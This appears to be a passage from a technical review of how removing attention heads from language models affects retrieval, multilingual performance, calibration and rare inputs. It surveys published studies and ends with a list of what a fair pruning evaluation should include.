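averaged over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's result on the needle test fell below 50%. Switching off random heads did much less damage.

The same heads could seem unnecessary on common benchmarks. Switching them off in Mistral-7B-Instruct hardly affected scores on MMLU, GSM8K or MuSiQue (a test that requires combining several facts) when the model had to answer immediately, but performance dropped substantially when it wrote out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues explain that written reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps, while a direct answer can rely on knowledge in the feed-forward blocks. This comparison is less convincing for GSM8K, because models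 usually solve few mathematics problems without written working, so their accuracy cannot fall much. In a more realistic test, the model had to answer questions about recent news articles using the text of the articles, and its scores fell by up to 23.1%.

If only some retrieval heads are removed, a model can still give a partial answer, which a lenient scorer could accept. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, twelve heads copied part of the needle (the fact hidden in a long text) in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain words. Without the strongest heads, a model might recall that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich but omit the park where one should eat it.

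*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still detects retrieval heads by this copying score. The score measures only literal copying, so a head that helps locate the needle without copying from it can score zero.

### Other languages

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT*, extended their random-pruning experiments to a BERT pretrained on 104 languages. They pruned and fine-tuned the model as before, then compared its performance on English tasks and on XNLI, a version of MultiNLI in many languages. For XNLI, they fine-tuned it only on English examples.

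| Heads removed | Relative drop, four English tasks | Relative drop, XNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2% | about 5% |
| 90% | about 7.5% | 10% to 15% |

On the English tasks, the multilingual model tolerated pruning as well as ordinary BERT did, so testing only in English would have missed most of the loss. Performance fell more in languages with little pretraining text, and in Turkish and Swahili, which build long words from many parts. Budhraja and colleagues can't fully separate these two causes, because most of the languages with ample text also resemble English in word order. Retraining may also have widened the gap, because fine-tuning on English directly trains the remaining heads to recover English performance and helps Swahili only indirectly.

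A model doesn't need many heads to learn to transfer between languages. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) trained bilingual models with the same number of parameters but 1 to 24 heads per layer, and measured the gap in XNLI accuracy between Russian and a disguised form of English. The gap was 14.2 points with one head, 13.3 with twelve and 14.0 with 24. As in the earlier training comparisons, a model can depend on heads it would not have needed if it had been trained without them.

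Translation models contain a few heads that matter for some languages but not others. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, studied a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. For each language separately, they repeatedly removed the head whose removal did the least damage, without retraining. One cross-attention head ranked least important for Korean, so a developer who tested only Korean would remove it first. Removing it raised BLEU by 0.03 for Korean but lowered it by up to 0.5 for the other languages.

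Such heads were rare. The most important heads were largely the same for all five languages, and the model could lose about 30% of its heads with little effect on any language. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between pruning with a language's own ranking and with a shared one. They picked the Korean example by looking for the heads whose ranks varied most, so the size of its effect may be partly due to chance.

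In Held and Yang's multilingual model, only two heads ranked in the top 20 for every language. Almost none would by chance, but noise in many separate rankings also reduces the overlap, so the other heads aren't necessarily specific to a language.

### Calibration and trained behaviour

A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers to which it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Pruning can change calibration without changing accuracy. If it lowers the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 55%, the model still chooses that answer.

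Some heads are known to affect confidence. Removing the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small could leave most answers unchanged but make the model overconfident about repeated words. Removing heads that contribute to overconfident errors could reduce overconfidence. The logit gaps in GPT-2-XL show that pruning can change confidence substantially, but not whether calibration improved. Testing that would require comparing the model's probabilities with the share of correct answers.

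Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a benchmark of ordinary questions can't show whether pruning has weakened such safety-trained behaviour.

### Heads that only some inputs use

Removing a head can hurt a model's performance on some inputs even if the head is unnecessary for most. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested OPT models with 30 to 175 billion parameters by running each input twice. The first run recorded which heads produced large outputs, and the second used only those heads. On average, they could silence about 80% of the heads for a given token and get similar predictions.

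Liu and colleagues stress that skipping heads in this way differs from pruning them, because different inputs needed different heads. Using a first run to find those heads saves no time, since that run computes every head. They therefore trained a small network for each layer to predict from the current token's vector which heads to use. With about half of the heads skipped in OPT-175B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.82 to 10.87, and results on seven other tasks barely changed. With the same share of heads skipped, accuracy fell when the selection used only the token itself and not its context.

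Suppose 1% of tokens need a particular head. A predictor could skip it 99% of the time, but the chance that a 500-token answer needs it at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Deleting the head would therefore affect nearly every long answer, though perhaps only at one or two tokens.

Liu and colleagues also counted the heads that at least one input in a batch used. The number grew more slowly than the batch, which they take as a sign that a few heads serve many inputs and most serve few. However, the number would also grow more slowly than the batch if inputs used heads at random. If every input used a random 20% of heads, two inputs would use 36% between them and four would use 59%. The measured growth would have to be slower than this to support their explanation.

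### What compressed networks lose first

Research on other kinds of pruning has examined in more detail the losses that a stable average can hide. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning, deleting the smallest weights during training. With half of the weights removed, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but in 170 of the 1,000 classes it changed significantly more or less than the average did. With 90% removed, this was true of 637 classes. The classes that lost accuracy lost far more on average than the others gained.

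They also identified images for which the pruned models' most common answer differed from the unpruned models'. People judged that 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. But 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so a changed answer wasn't always worse.

Using 16-bit weights barely affects accuracy, so the results for those models roughly indicate the noise level. They had 58 significantly changed classes, close to the 50 expected by chance at the 5% level, and 2,019 changed images. Pruning half of the weights changed 2,193 images. The class results are therefore good evidence that 50% pruning damages some classes more than others, but most of the changed images may reflect ordinary differences between training runs.

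Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied the same comparison to text. They tested both BERT and an older type of network, using eight ways of pruning weights. On SNLI, removing 20% of BERT's weights changed its most common answer for 3% to 8% of examples, and removing half changed it for 5% to 26%. The affected texts were longer and harder to read, and didn't come only from rare categories.

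Tropeano and colleagues emphasize that accuracy fell much more on the examples where pruning changed the most common answer than on the whole test. This follows largely from how they chose the examples, because the accuracy of the most common answer can change only where that answer changes. Grouping examples by a property measured before pruning avoids this problem.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways, including adding noise, deleting weights and removing layers. They measured how rare each answer was by counting how often it occurs in a large collection of training text. Among country capitals that the intact models knew, those that appeared less often alongside their country failed earlier, with a median correlation of 0.42 between frequency and survival.

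For facts about capitals, Wang and Bagci found that the capital's frequency predicted whether a fact survived compression when they held the country's frequency constant. The country's frequency predicted little once they controlled for the capital's. This helps to explain why an earlier study, which grouped facts by how well known the subject was, found that compression spared facts about obscure subjects.

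They describe the share of a task's accuracy above guessing that remains as

c ≈ e^(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. With random damage, n was typically 1.5 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing one from a list, and 8 times as large for a format that required writing the answer twice. Damage that leaves 80% of performance at choosing would therefore leave about 72% at writing and 17% in the strict format. Most failures in the strict format broke the required template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer.

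Tasks failed in a similar order across different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Wang and Bagci limit this conclusion to short answers, because only 10 of 16 results on longer tasks kept their position. They also didn't remove attention heads selectively, so the order may differ for head pruning.

Pruning can make a correct answer less likely without deleting it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this for many questions after removing half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights. The model's accuracy at writing answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Of the Swahili questions that the intact model could answer both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list, 39% became answerable only from a list. Across languages, the first token of the right answer typically still ranked third or fourth in such cases. Accuracy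 when the model always chose the most likely token fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

### Evidence that importance carries over

A head's importance on one test often holds on others. Michel and colleagues found this across different kinds of text, and the translation heads that Kim and colleagues studied mostly served all five languages. Retrieval scores also correlated above 0.8 between base models and their fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between model families.

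In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues found a 71% overlap between the top heads for ReCoRD and COPA, which still leaves out about 400 of COPA's 1,382 top heads. A shared ranking protects heads that many tasks use but does little to protect a head that matters only for rare inputs, because such a head scores low in any average.

### What a fair test should include

A developer who wants to claim that removing heads is harmless needs more than a stable benchmark score. A fair test would include:

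- **Text and tasks that played no part in choosing the heads.** Perplexity on one collection of text isn't enough. Sok and colleagues found that the pruned models with the lowest perplexity sometimes did worse on multiple-choice questions.
- **Sets built around rare needs**, such as retrieval from long texts, uncommon facts and every language the model is supposed to support. If a pruned model passes 500 random items without a new error, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.
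- **Written answers as well as choices from a list**, with separate scores for content and format.
- **The change on each item**, with results for groups defined before pruning and for the worst-affected items, as well as a check of calibration.
- **Controls for noise and general damage.** These are repeated runs, several random selections of equally many heads and, if the pruned model gets further training, an intact model with the same training.
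- **An attempt to recover failed answers** with sampling, a longer prompt or a solved example. If the answer comes back, the removed heads helped to produce it but weren't the only place where the model stored it.
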